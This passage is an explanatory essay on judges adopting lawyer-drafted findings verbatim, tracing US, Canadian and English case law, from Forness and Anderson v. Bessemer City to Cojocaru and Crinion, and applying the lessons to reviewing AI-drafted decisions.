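# Verbatim adoption of drafted findings, and what it teaches about reviewing AI-drafted decisions

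## Who drafts a court's findings and what an appeal checks

Verbatim adoption happens when a judge signs, as the court's own decision, a text that one party's lawyer wrote. The practice is common in the United States and usually lawful. Appeal judges have complained about it since at least the 1940s because they cannot easily tell whether the trial judge decided the case or only signed the draft. The same doubt now applies to decisions drafted by an AI system.

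A judge may contribute very little to a decree, as an Iowa divorce shows. In June 2016 Edward Jacobson, a state trial judge in Plymouth County, called Audra Presuhn's lawyer and asked her to write the final decree, mostly in her client's favour. He corrected one typo and filed it. Nobody told the lawyer for the husband, Troy Presuhn. That lawyer became suspicious at a later hearing on the decree's meaning, when the judge complained, "I didn't write this thing." According to ABA Journal's *Couple's divorce terms are vacated because of judge's ghostwritten opinion*, another district judge eventually cancelled everything in the decree except the divorce.

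Jacobson estimated that he had made such requests at least 200 times in 16 years and some 2,000 cases, as the Associated Press' *Investigators* reported, though he did not always receive a text or use it. Two reviewers appointed by the state court administrator went through about 9,500 archived emails and found 13 cases in which he had used one side's wording without telling the other. Jacobson thought everyone in his district worked this way. A lawyer writing on LexBlog agreed that judges commonly ask one attorney to write an order, but added that the other side normally knows about it and sees the draft.

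### The documents a judge signs

Findings of fact are a judge's written statement of what happened, in a case heard without a jury. Conclusions of law are the judge's statement of the legal rules and how they apply to those facts. An order is a direction with legal force, such as a command to pay or a schedule for seeing the children, and the order that ends a case is usually called a judgment or decree. An opinion is the judge's explanation in prose. One document may do all of this, and the Presuhn decree had to settle facts, law and money together.

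A draft of any of these that a lawyer writes for the judge to sign is called a proposed order or a set of proposed findings. Judges collect these drafts in different ways. Freudenthal, a federal judge in Wyoming, requires them from both sides. *Judge Freudenthal's Guidelines for Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* calls for simple declarative sentences based on the evidence each side expects to present, so a judge who copied such a draft unchanged would be adopting a prediction of the evidence. Jacobson asked only the winner, and only after he had made up his mind. Judges sometimes copy without requesting a draft. *Unoriginal Sin* (2025), an article on judicial plagiarism, describes an opinion whose legal reasoning came almost word for word from the defendant's own memorandum, with small changes to punctuation and verb tense.

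### Why judges ask, and what they get

Jacobson saw no harm in asking a single lawyer to draft a ruling if he had already reached his decision and was pressed for time, according to ABA Journal's *Retired judge wrongly used ghostwritten rulings without notifying opposing parties, report says*. A shortage of staff has long been another reason. In 1942 the federal appeal court in New York remarked that trial judges had too few law clerks, the lawyers who research and draft for a judge, and that with more clerks they would spend more time on the facts. Congress has since provided for more clerks, but records have grown too. The federal judge who wrote *Judging AI* (2025) had presided over a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript, and describes fact-finding as often the most time-consuming part of the work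 after a trial without a jury. The Better Chancery Practice Blog's *Writing Your Way to a Win* (2012) notes that judges who call for proposed findings do so more often than not in complex cases, and it presents the invitation as one any trial lawyer would eagerly accept.

Procedure can also lead the winning lawyer to draft the order. The law firm Mitchell Williams' *Practice Pointer Orders Drafted by Opposing Counsel* explains that in Arkansas, a ruling announced in court has no effect until someone writes it down and files it. The winner has the most reason to hurry, so tends to write it. The lawyer is supposed to record only what the judge said, but the firm warns that the draft may favour the client more than the ruling did. If the two differ, courts seem to assume that the judge had a change of mind, which is generous because it attributes the lawyer's embellishment to the judge.

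Judges speaking from the bench discuss several issues, think aloud and leave details open. A writer at Above the Law points out that lawyers can leave the same hearing with different ideas of what the judge decided. The lawyer who drafts the findings will naturally resolve the doubt in the client's favour, and can do so without being dishonest.

A second fault, omission, is harder to see. In *City of New York v. McLain Lines, Inc* (Frank, 1945), a barge owner blamed a city ferryboat for making the swells that damaged a barge under tow. The trial judge announced a decision orally and a month later filed findings largely written by the barge owner's lawyers. The case depended on how far the ferry had been from the tug when it crossed ahead. Witnesses disagreed about the distance, and the findings did not give it. Judge Frank thought this was "perhaps" because of how the findings were prepared.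 The evidence supports no more than that, since judges leave gaps in their own writing too. But a winning advocate has no motive to dwell on the weakest point in the case, whereas a judge working through the testimony would have had to consider it.

Carter and Wagner (1964), in *Findings of Fact*, defended the practice. Carter was a federal trial judge in southern California, where a local rule required the winning lawyer to prepare findings within five days. They concede that all but one of the federal appeal courts had denounced the practice. The Supreme Court later criticized it too, in Anderson v. Bessemer City (1985), which LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) quotes. Carter and Wagner argue that drafts save a great deal of time, that lawyers sometimes propose findings the judge would have missed, and that a draft becomes the judge's own if the judge studies it conscientiously before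 adopting or changing it. The critics' case is strongest against judges who sign automatically, and Carter and Wagner agree with them on that point. They disagree about whether anyone can rely on the judge having studied the draft.

### Rule 52 and the three levels of review

An appeal court works from the written record rather than holding a new trial, and how far it defers to the trial judge depends on the kind of question. In federal civil cases without a jury, *Rule 52(a)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to "find the facts specially" and state the conclusions of law separately, either aloud on the record or in writing. The duty also covers rulings on temporary injunctions, but not most motions, so a judge who ends a case before trial can often do so without findings. An appeal court must leave findings of fact in place unless they are "clearly erroneous", and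 must give due regard to the trial judge's chance to assess the witnesses. State courts have their own rules, which are often similar. Minnesota's *Rule 52. Findings by the Court*, published by the state's Office of the Revisor of Statutes, is nearly identical on these points.

The federal rule does not forbid a judge to use someone else's words. It even treats the findings of a master, a person the court appoints to hear part of a case, as the court's own once the court adopts them. The only warning is in the advisory committee's note of 1946, where the committee wrote that findings should be the judge's own determination and not "the long, often argumentative statements of successful counsel". Committee notes guide judges but do not bind them, and that sentence was never added to the rule.

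Under the clearly erroneous standard, the first of the three levels, an appeal court can overturn a finding of fact only if, having read all the evidence, it is left with "the definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". This can require appeal judges to accept findings they doubt. In the ferry case, Frank's court thought the tug captain's testimony highly unreliable and would have put the two vessels about a mile apart had it been free to do so. It still accepted the trial judge's finding of where they had met, which rested on that testimony and implied a distance of at least half a mile. The court struck down only the further finding that the ferry's speed had been "excessive".

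An appeal court reviews for abuse of discretion where the law leaves the judge a choice, and it asks whether that choice was permissible. This standard applies to rulings under Rule 11, which allows judges to punish lawyers for filing papers without a proper basis. Newman (2026), in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, recounts that the Supreme Court chose it for these rulings in 1990 because the trial judge is better placed to gather the relevant facts. The Court also said that in this setting the standard was indistinguishable from clear error, so there is no sharp boundary between the two deferential standards.

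An appeal court reviews questions of law de novo, which means it considers them afresh and owes the trial judge no deference. A staff outline from the Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeal court for the western states, gives the meaning of a statute as a standard example. If the trial judge misread the Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance, the appeal court corrects the reading.

Many disputes involve both fact and law. Whether a driver was negligent, for example, depends on what the driver did and on what the law expects of drivers. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. Since 2018, the Supreme Court has based the level of review on whether answering such a question takes "primarily legal or factual work", an approach it restated in 2025. A mixed question that is mostly factual currently gets the more protective review. Newman, a senior appeal judge, doubts the logic, because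 applying a broad standard to particular facts sounds to him like a legal task, however many facts there are.

So whoever writes the findings has some control over how much of the decision an appeal court can correct. Carter and Wagner describe judges who "sew up" a party by stating the facts so that the legal result follows from them, leaving nothing to challenge on appeal. A lawyer drafting for a client has a stronger motive to do this than any judge. Frank had explained in an earlier case, United States v. Forness (1942), that applying the right rule to the wrong facts gives as bad a decision as applying the wrong rule to the right facts, but that an appeal court can readily correct only the wrong rule.

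Appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings for reasons that hold only if the judge actually found the facts. One reason is that the judge watched the witnesses. Some appeal courts inferred that findings based only on documents deserved less deference, but the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure rejected that argument in 1985. The committee gave a second reason, which it thought outweighed the first: stability and economy require that one court, the trial court, find the facts. If the judge signed a draft without weighing anything, the findings do not reflect what the judge saw of the witnesses, and the trial court has not found the facts. An appeal court that does not know this will defer anyway. The Iowa reviewers said that because Jacobson's drafts were undisclosed, appeal courts had "no reason to scrutinize the findings and conclusions of the trial court more carefully", in words quoted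 by the Associated Press.

### What written findings are for

Of the purposes findings serve, judges have defended discipline most warmly. In the Forness opinion, Frank wrote that making the trial judge careful is a more important function of findings than the convenience of appeal courts. A strong impression of what happened, he explained, often gives way when the judge tries to set it down in precise words. J. Skelly Wright, another federal judge, told new colleagues that findings prevent "shooting from the hip". On this view, writing the findings tests the decision, and a judge who receives finished prose has skipped that test. Reading a draft closely may be a partial substitute. How good a substitute depends on human attention, about which the legal sources contain more assumptions than evidence.

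Findings also tell the losing party why they lost. In 1962 a federal appeal court required clear statements of the ultimate facts so that "both the appellant and this court" would know the basis of the judgment. A person deciding whether to appeal needs to know what the judge believed, and needs some reason to think the findings express the judge's own view. Chad Krastel, whose divorce was among the 13 Iowa cases, told the Associated Press that the judge "'wrote' the decree completely" in his ex-wife's favour, with the verb in quotation marks.

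An appeal court reviews the trial judge's findings, and when they are thin it has to guess at the judge's reasoning. Carter and Wagner give the example of David Irish, a boy struck by a mail truck. The trial judge in his case wrote little more on liability than that the driver had not been negligent. The appeal judges could not tell which testimony the judge had believed, or why, so in 1955 they sent the case back for proper findings. Carter and Wagner add that later courts consult findings to learn exactly what an earlier case settled, so that the parties cannot litigate it again.

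A lawyer's draft serves some of these purposes better than others. It may serve the appeal court and later courts well, since a good advocate writes fully and cites the record, and the judge in Irish might have done better with one. It explains the result to the loser, but in the opponent's words. It is most likely to fail at disciplining the judge, and that failure is the hardest to detect, because a thorough draft looks the same whether the judge spent a week or a minute on it.

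### Three routes for AI text

An AI-drafted decision is one that an AI system wrote wholly or largely and that a person then issued in their own name. For example, a party's lawyer may have an AI system write the proposed order and submit it like any other, perhaps without the judge knowing. This is the old practice of lawyers drafting orders for judges, done with a new tool, and the draft is still written to serve a client.

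The judge or the judge's staff may instead generate a draft in chambers, where no adversary sees it before it becomes the decision. In *Judging AI*, the judge in the Texas election case describes trying this with Merlin, a document-review product that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model well behind those of late 2026. The judge did so only after publishing the court's own findings on the claim, and does not use such tools for orders that the court files. The first attempt, on a single free-speech claim, produced 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant, and discussed parties who had already left the case. It also applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs had proposed. The judge had independently chosen the same standard, but suspected that the software applied it merely because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, which would mean that the draft leaned towards one side even though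 no advocate wrote it.

The remaining route is through government agencies, whose decisions on benefits, permits and the like far outnumber court trials. An agency's own system may draft the decision for an official to sign, so the institution answerable for the result also supplies the draft.

In each of these settings, a person signs reasons that someone or something else drafted, and a reviewer cannot tell from the finished text alone whether the signer weighed the record. Courts have faced this problem with lawyers' drafts for more than eighty years. The presumptions, checks and remedies they developed are the closest thing to tested practice for reviewing AI-drafted decisions.

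## How much deference a copied finding receives on appeal

A federal appeal court gives a finding that a judge copied from a party's draft the same deference as one the judge wrote. The Supreme Court stated this rule most fully in 1985, in a case about a small-town recreation job. By then the Court had criticized such copying for forty years, and the appeal courts had split over whether that criticism should affect their review.

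### The rule before 1985

Frank (1942) described fact-finding as a discipline in *United States v. Forness*, an appeal in which he thought the trial judge had skipped it. The Seneca Nation wanted to cancel a 99-year lease of land in Salamanca, New York, whose tenants had ignored the $4 annual rent for eight years. The trial judge ruled for the tenants and filed both an opinion and findings. Frank compared the two and thought the judge had "mechanically adopted" the tenants' proposed findings. Some findings had no evidence behind them, and some did not agree with the judge's own opinion. The appeal record also contained proposed findings and objections, which helped Frank see the copying, although he noted that including them was improper.

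Frank's court reversed the judgment, but he did not propose a stricter standard of review for copied findings. He advised trial judges to file their findings with the opinion, while the evidence was fresh, and to let the parties object afterwards. He also worried that careless fact-finding is less likely to be detected than dishonest fact-finding, which he trusted was rare.

Two years later, the Supreme Court heard a direct complaint about copying in United States v. Crescent Amusement Co. (1944). The government had accused a group of cinema companies of pooling their buying power to crush competitors. The companies objected that the trial court had taken its findings mainly verbatim from the government's brief, as the Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported. Justice Douglas conceded that the findings left "much to be desired", but the Court sustained them because the evidence supported them.

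Douglas returned to the subject twenty years later in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964), in which the government challenged El Paso's purchase of a rival pipeline company, Pacific Northwest. After closing arguments, the trial judge ruled for the companies from the bench and said he would not write an opinion. He told their lawyer, "Prepare the findings and conclusions and judgment." The companies submitted 130 findings of fact and one conclusion of law, and the judge reportedly adopted all of them word for word. Douglas wrote that these findings were "not the product of the workings of the district judge's mind" but were "formally his", and would stand if the evidence supported them. He added that findings from a disinterested mind are more helpful to an appeal court.

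In a footnote, Douglas reprinted Skelly Wright's warning to new trial judges to avoid "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". Lawyers rightly state their own side as strongly as they can, Wright said, so the findings "won't be worth the paper they are written on" to an appeal court trying to learn why the judge decided the case. Wright went further than Douglas, calling the habit a failure to comply with Rule 52 and an abandonment of the judge's duty. That would seem to call for some sanction, but Douglas quoted him with apparent approval and imposed none.

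The rule of deference made no difference to the result in El Paso. The Court ordered the companies to separate because the copied findings addressed the wrong question. The findings were that Pacific Northwest could not have obtained the customers, financing or permits to sell gas in California. Douglas thought this irrelevant under a statute concerned with probable effects on competition. It was enough that Pacific Northwest had tried to enter the market and that El Paso had responded by cutting its price to one large customer from 40 to 30 cents per thousand cubic feet. Because the Court was mostly correcting a legal error on undisputed facts, El Paso is a weaker precedent for deferring to copied findings than its wording suggests.

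The Court touched on the matter again in United States v. Marine Bancorporation (1974), a bank-merger case. When Justice White surveyed the precedents in 1985, he cited one of its footnotes to show both that the Court had criticized verbatim adoption and that copied findings can still be reversed only if clearly erroneous.

### How the appeal courts divided

Appeal courts that disapproved of copied findings still had to decide what to do about them. Hall (1984), in *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman*, surveyed their answers for lawyers on the losing side of a school segregation case in Kansas City. The trial judge had heard 140 witnesses and condensed 493 pages of the suburban school districts' proposed findings into 105 pages of his own, with few other changes. Hall was looking for ways to attack such findings, so the survey leans towards the critics. Even so, Hall found no court that would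 reverse a judgment solely because the trial judge had announced a winner and then asked only that side for findings.

The First Circuit, the federal appeal court for most of New England and Puerto Rico, took one of the stricter positions in In re Las Colinas (1970). The bankruptcy court had allowed a bank to auction a Puerto Rican company's mortgaged property. By Hall's account, the First Circuit wanted judges to copy proposed findings only in "extraordinary cases", such as highly technical ones. Where a judge had copied, it would make a "most searching examination" for error and feel more justified in sending a close case back. It reasoned that copying could cast doubt on whether the judge had thought independently. The court did not hold that copying had denied anyone due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but it vacated the judgment and sent the case back, as it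 recalled in a later case from the same dispute.

The Fifth Circuit, which then covered the southern states from Texas to Florida, refused to follow *Las Colinas* in *Volkswagen of America, Inc. v. Jahre* (1973). A shipload of cars had arrived in New Orleans with rust and water damage, and the parties disputed whether the damage happened at sea or before loading. The trial judge copied the shipowner's proposed findings verbatim. Citing *Las Colinas*, the car importer and its insurer asked the appeal court to treat the findings as "clearly suspect". The court replied that once a judge enters findings, they "become formally his", and the normal standard applies. It disapproved of accepting drafts uncritically, but would not suspend Rule 52 on that ground.

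Volkswagen is a hard case for deference because the trial judge heard no witnesses. The parties had submitted everything on paper, so the appeal judges were reading the same material that the trial judge had. Although they refused to apply any "extraordinary standard", they said they had "parsed and thoroughly scrutinized the entire record" before affirming. It is not obvious how the First Circuit's searching examination would have differed from that.

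Eight years later the Fifth Circuit gave a better reason for deferring. A drilling barge called the Margaret had sunk at a shipyard 26 hours after mooring there for hurricane repairs. The trial judge blamed the yard, whose workers had removed the manhole covers from the lower hulls and left them unattended, and took his findings almost entirely from the barge owner's submission. In *ODECO, Inc. v. Avondale Shipyards, Inc.*, Politz (1981) repeated an earlier observation that findings are not condemned merely because a court "penned its name to a manuscript authored by an advocate". But he deferred because, he wrote, the record showed that the judge had fully understood the issues and adequately performed the "decision reaching process".

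Politz did not explain in detail what in the record persuaded him. His opinion quotes a passage in which the trial judge gave specific reasons for disbelieving the yard's insurance manager, including that the manager's memoranda from the time did not mention the assurance he claimed to have received. The passage would be good evidence of careful judging only if the judge wrote it, and it is unclear from the opinion whether the judge or the barge owner's lawyer did.

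Other courts fell between these positions or moved from one to another. Hall reported that the Third Circuit gave copied findings less weight, while the Sixth, Seventh and District of Columbia Circuits generally presumed that the trial judge had checked the draft before signing. The Fourth Circuit had gone furthest, treating copying in a 1983 job discrimination case as a ground for deciding the facts afresh or remanding. Hall placed the Fifth Circuit both among the courts that applied the ordinary standard regardless of who wrote the findings and among those that gave copied findings "special scrutiny". The terms were so loose that a lawyer could find support in the same circuit for either side.

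### Anderson v. Bessemer City

The Supreme Court considered the question in an appeal from the Fourth Circuit. In 1975 Bessemer City, North Carolina, needed a director for its recreation programme, and a committee of four men and one woman interviewed eight applicants. The men voted for Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old who had recently graduated in physical education. The woman, Auddie Boone, voted for Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher and the only female applicant. Anderson sued for sex discrimination. In September 1982 Judge McMillan held a two-day trial without a jury, at which Anderson, Kincaid and all five committee members testified.

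McMillan issued a short memorandum two days after the trial, apparently from memory and without a transcript. He ruled for Anderson, finding that she was better qualified than Kincaid and that she was the only candidate the committee had asked questions implying that a woman should be at home instead of working at night. He also asked her lawyer to submit fuller findings consistent with the memorandum. After settlement attempts failed, the lawyer sent a draft that was 28 pages long by the city's count. McMillan asked the city to respond. It filed detailed objections, Anderson's lawyer answered them, and McMillan then issued his own findings and awarded Anderson $30,397 in back pay.

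Judge McMillan's final text differed from the draft. The *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1984), which supported Anderson in the Supreme Court, listed passages that he appeared to have reworded himself or changed in response to the city's comments. Anderson's lawyer, Jonathan Wallas, said that McMillan had also added many references to the trial transcript.

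One of these changes was disputed at the oral argument, recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Phyllis A. Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1984). According to the city's lawyer, Philip Van Hoy, both the memorandum and the draft stated that nobody had asked Kincaid about night work. The city objected that the testimony showed otherwise. There was evidence, for example, that Boone had said to Kincaid at his interview, "and your new bride won't mind". In the final version, McMillan accepted that Boone had commented on Kincaid's wife, but found that the comment was facetious and that Boone made it because she was annoyed that only Anderson had faced such questions.

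Van Hoy saw this as a repair. McMillan had already announced who won, and when the city pointed out a mistake, he produced a credibility judgment that preserved the result. White counted the changes to the findings about the interview questions among the signs that McMillan had not simply accepted the draft. The change is consistent with both views. It is good evidence that McMillan read the objection and dealt with it, but we can infer little from it about whether any objection could have led him to change the outcome.

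The Fourth Circuit reversed McMillan. It rejected his findings that Anderson was the best candidate, that only she had faced the questions, and that the men were biased. It said the way he had prepared his opinion justified its "close scrutiny of the record". The court thought neither the city's chance to object nor the changes to the draft cured the problem, because McMillan had asked for findings after announcing the winner and had then adopted their "substance".

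### The holding and the criticism

The Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory in March 1985. White (1985) wrote for eight Justices in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, and Justice Blackmun agreed only in the result. White first acknowledged that the Court had criticized judges for adopting the winner's findings verbatim, particularly when these were bare conclusions without citations to the record. He also acknowledged that a lawyer who already knows the judge has ruled for the client may overreach and exaggerate.

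He then wrote that the Court's earlier discussions suggested that even findings adopted verbatim are "those of the court" and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. The criticism of copying therefore does not change the standard of review. An appeal court applying this standard may tell a trial judge to stop copying, but it may not set a finding aside because it was copied.

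White also explained why McMillan's findings did not deserve the criticism "in any event". The judge had provided the framework in his memorandum, the city had responded at length, and the final findings differed considerably from the draft in organization and content, so White saw no reason to doubt that they were "the judge's own considered conclusions". The government's brief had made the same two arguments in the same order, first that copying could not justify fresh fact-finding and then that these findings were the product of independent judgment.

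These two arguments in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985) lead to rules of different breadth. If the Court relied on the first, a judge's signature is enough to secure ordinary deference. If it relied on the second, it decided only that a judge who sets the terms of a draft, hears objections and revises it gets ordinary deference. The opinion's official summary states the holding in the narrower way. The broader statement is usually taken as the rule, and earlier cases support it, but the findings before the Court in *Anderson* were not wholly copied.

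The rest of the opinion strengthened deference to all findings. White rejected the idea that findings based only on documents deserve less deference, which he traced to another of Frank's opinions. If the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous. When several witnesses each tell a coherent story that no outside evidence contradicts, a finding based on the judge's decision to believe one of them "can virtually never be clear error".

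White applied this to the two candidates' qualifications. McMillan had thought the job needed someone who could run a varied programme, which favoured Anderson. The Fourth Circuit had thought it was mainly about athletics, which favoured Kincaid. White found neither reading implausible and indicated that he would probably have upheld either one if a trial judge had adopted it. Anderson therefore prevailed on this issue because McMillan had preferred her account. The broader rule would have given the same protection to a draft that a judge had signed without reading, even though that judge would not have preferred either account.

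### Mississippi abandons heightened scrutiny

State courts do not have to follow Bessemer when they review their own judges, and Mississippi kept a stricter rule for another quarter of a century. Its chancellors are judges who decide divorces and many business disputes without a jury. In Rice Researchers v. Hiter (1987), the state supreme court allowed chancellors to adopt a party's findings but warned that "the judge is a judge and not a rubber stamp". It upheld the chancellor's procedure, which had included drafts from both sides and a hearing on them, but said that copying reduced the deference it owed the findings. As late as July 2010, Justice Dickinson wrote for the court that it must read copied findings "with a more critical eye".

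Six months later Dickinson wrote the opinion that ended the rule, in Bluewater Logistics v. Williford (2011), a case about a man whose fellow owners had forced him out of a company. Dickinson considered two possible meanings of heightened scrutiny. It might mean more careful review, but appeal judges already had a duty to review every case carefully. Or it might mean a different standard of review, but he could find no authority explaining what that standard was. The court went back to its ordinary test, abuse of discretion.

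Thus Blogged Anderson's *Judicial amnesia?* (2011) suggests that the court had forgotten how to do something it had done in 2010. In a separate opinion that the blog quotes at length, Chief Justice Waller thought it clear enough that the court still defers to copied findings but examines the record more closely because it is more alert to possible error. He also thought the court should not have reached the issue, because the losing side had not put the winner's proposed findings in the appeal record, so nothing showed that the chancellor had copied them. Any rule that depends on copying will be hard to apply when nobody preserves the draft.

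A later Mississippi divorce case raises doubts about how much the standard matters. In Burnham v. Burnham, the chancellor adopted the wife's proposed findings. The state's intermediate appeal court applied heightened scrutiny, which Bluewater had supposedly abolished, and affirmed. In November 2015 the state supreme court held that the more deferential standard applied, but reversed because the record did not support several of the findings, especially those about dissipated assets. Better Chancery's *A Bluewater Bravo* (2016) draws the lesson that lawyers who take liberties with the facts in a draft can lose the case on appeal. One divorce proves little about the two standards, but it suggests that ordinary review can be more effective when judges check the findings against the record than heightened review when they do not.

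Iowa may have kept some form of closer review, as the reviewers of Judge Jacobson's emails assumed.

### Whether closer reading solves the problem

Good arguments support equal deference. White reasoned that trial judges become expert at finding facts, and that repeating their work on appeal would take enormous effort and add very little accuracy. He also thought that parties who had already had to persuade one judge should not have to persuade three more. The argument about effort applies equally to copied findings, because repeating the judge's work takes just as much effort when a lawyer wrote the findings.

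Wallas also argued that reversal would be unfair to Anderson. McMillan had ruled for her within days of the trial and had chosen how to prepare the findings, so taking the judgment away would penalize her for the judge's procedure. This is a persuasive objection to automatic reversal, but a less persuasive one to a closer reading of the record, which should do a winner no harm if the draft was accurate. Hall pointed out, however, that if appeal judges must go through the whole record because a trial judge copied, much of the time saved at trial may be lost on appeal.

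White's argument from expertise is harder to apply to copied findings because it assumes that the judge used that expertise. In *Schwerman Trucking Co. v. Gartland Steamship Company* (1974), Chief Judge Swygert of the Seventh Circuit wrote that an appeal court can apply the clearly erroneous standard with confidence only when the findings are substantially the trial judge's own work. Hall counted the Seventh Circuit among the more tolerant courts.

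Thus Blogged Anderson illustrates the objection with two juries. The first deliberates right after the trial and returns a verdict. The second jury's members go home, receive proposed findings from both sides by mail some weeks later, and sign one set unchanged. The blog questions whether anyone would give the second verdict the same respect.

A Mississippi chancellor, Judge Primeaux, replied in the comments by asking why it should matter who wrote a draft if it exactly captures what the judge heard and concluded. He argued that copying a draft doesn't imply that the judge stopped thinking. He added that juries make no detailed findings, yet appeal courts still review their verdicts.

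Primeaux is right that copying does not prove that a judge abdicated, which was also Carter and Wagner's point. His comparison with juries is less convincing. Courts defer to a jury that gives no reasons partly because they know that it deliberated, and that neither party's lawyer was in the room when it did. They don't know the same about a judge alone with one side's draft. The blogger conceded that verbatim adoption would not be a worry if every chancellor were as conscientious as Primeaux. The two therefore disagreed mainly about how often judges sign without deciding, as did Carter and Wagner and their critics. Neither Primeaux nor the blogger had any figures.

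Heightened scrutiny is a poor way to resolve that disagreement. Justice O'Connor told Van Hoy that she had difficulty seeing how the Fourth Circuit could have scrutinized the record more closely while still conducting a normal Rule 52 review. Van Hoy answered that the standard stays the same, but the appeal court stops assuming that the record is likely to support the findings and looks for itself. He admitted to the U.S. Supreme Court that this "may be a pretty fine distinction". His account is still more precise than those most of the appeal courts had given. Using this method, judges who check each finding against the record will catch the ones that have no evidence behind them, as the Mississippi court did in Burnham.

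Appeal judges who review a copied finding more closely will not catch a trial judge who never made a choice. Suppose McMillan had signed Anderson's draft without thinking about it. The appeal judges could have read the whole transcript and correctly concluded that the evidence supported the finding that she was better qualified, but they would have concluded the same about the opposite finding. They needed to know whether a judge who had heard Boone and the other witnesses had chosen between the two findings, and they could not have learned that from the transcript. They also could not properly have made the choice themselves, because they had not heard the witnesses. If the trial judge did decide, the case for extra scrutiny is weak, and if he did not, the remedy is to have a trial judge decide.

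One of the Justices asked Van Hoy whether, if something was wrong with the procedure, the appeal court should examine the record more closely or tell the judge to start over. Van Hoy defended close scrutiny, which had won him the case in the Fourth Circuit. Telling the judge to start over better fits an objection to the procedure, but to decide which judges must do so, a court has to determine whether the judge exercised independent judgment. Applying a standard of review cannot settle that question.

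Politz had already addressed how much deference copied findings deserve in the barge case, and White did so in the second half of his discussion of copying. The Third Circuit sent a case back over the question in Bright v. Westmoreland County (2004), and federal courts have since had to consider it where state judges copied prosecutors' findings in death-penalty cases. The answer depends on the record the trial judge leaves. McMillan's included a memorandum that came before the draft, the city's written objections, and two texts that anyone could compare, while the judge in El Paso left a few sentences spoken from the bench, including an assurance that he had taken "a full, fair look at the evidence".

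## Copied reasons in Canada, England and Singapore

When a losing party in Canada complains that the judge copied the reasons, the appeal court asks directly whether the judge decided the case. It starts by assuming that the judge did, under the presumption of judicial integrity and impartiality. To rebut that presumption, the challenger has to produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person who knew the circumstances to conclude that the judge never considered the issues independently. English and Singaporean courts also require the challenger to make the case, although they look for somewhat different things.

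### Cojocaru: 321 paragraphs out of 368

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth in 2001, after his mother, who had previously had a caesarean, had a uterine rupture during labour at the British Columbia Women's Hospital. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves held the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded about $4 million. His reasons, as Commonwealth lawyers call a judge's written explanation, ran to 368 paragraphs. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports the provincial Court of Appeal's finding that Groves took 321 of them, or 87 per cent, almost word for word from the family's closing submissions without saying so. He wrote 40 himself and mixed the two in the remaining seven.

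Two of the three appeal judges ordered a new trial. In a passage quoted by CTV News, they wrote that comparing the two texts side by side left an "indelible impression" that Groves could not have applied his own reasoning. They thought he had treated none of the parties fairly, which would include the family he had ruled for. The third judge, Smith, found the copying troubling but saw signs that Groves had done his own analysis.

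The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously sided with Smith on this point in May 2013. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reprints much of Chief Justice McLachlin's opinion. The parties agreed that Groves's reasons explained his decision well enough for an appeal court to review it, so the complaint could only be about how he had reached it. McLachlin treated copying as possible evidence that the reasons "do not reflect the judge's thinking". But a judge can copy long passages on the facts and the law and still assess every issue fairly, so copying cannot prove this "without more".

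She also dismissed the charge of plagiarism, because readers value novels and term papers for their originality, while litigants need a judge to decide impartially. She added that acknowledging a source "tells us nothing" about whether the judge thought about the copied passage. That is right, but an acknowledgement does show the losing party where the passage came from.

McLachlin gave examples of evidence that could rebut the presumption: unintelligible reasons, a decision issued before the judge received submissions on an important issue, a judge telling someone that one side would win whatever the evidence showed, and extensive copying. A court may therefore count extensive copying as evidence, though it is not normally enough by itself. An Ontario appeal court had found enough evidence to rebut the presumption in Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia (1998). According to a summary in the comments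 on Slaw, the trial judge had copied everything from counsel's arguments, and nothing showed that he had tried to consider the case fairly.

Groves's reasons contained more evidence that he had considered the case himself. The official summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013) relies on his rejection of some of the family's key submissions. He also changed the amount of damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words. The rejections are the strongest evidence, because a judge who was merely transcribing the winner's argument would have no reason to depart from it.

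The Court then found serious errors in Groves's decision. It dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants and left only one obstetrician liable, for failing to warn the mother adequately about the risks of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. For example, Groves had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly, but no operating room with an anaesthetist was available in time to save the child from injury. He had not analysed causation in his reasons. McLachlin classed this as an error of substance that did not bear on whether he had decided the case independently.

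The two are hard to separate so completely. A missing step that would have hurt the winner is the same kind of gap that Frank suspected a lawyer's draft had caused in the New York ferry case. The gap alone doesn't prove that Groves followed the family's argument too closely, but it is some evidence that he did. The presumption resolved that doubt in his favour.

Copying from both sides does not avoid the problem, because a text made of two opposing arguments does not explain why one of them won, even if it favours neither side. On the day the Supreme Court heard Cojocaru, Alberta's Court of Appeal released University of Alberta v. Chang, in which the judgments under appeal consisted of excerpts pasted from both lawyers' written arguments. According to ABlawg (2012), the court ordered a rehearing so that the parties could have "a proper adjudication".

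### Crinion: the barrister's name in the file

The English Court of Appeal decided a more extreme case in the same month. IG Markets, a financial firm, had sued a father and son over large debts on their trading accounts. The father argued that his son had no authority to operate an account for him, and the parties eventually agreed that someone had forged the signature on the power of attorney. Judge Simon Brown asked both sides for written closing arguments, then edited the Word document from IG's barrister and issued the result as his judgment.

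About 94 per cent of the judgment came from the barrister's document, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013). The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) noted that Brown had left the document's structure unchanged. The file's properties still named IG's barrister as the author, according to Further or Alternatively's *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013).

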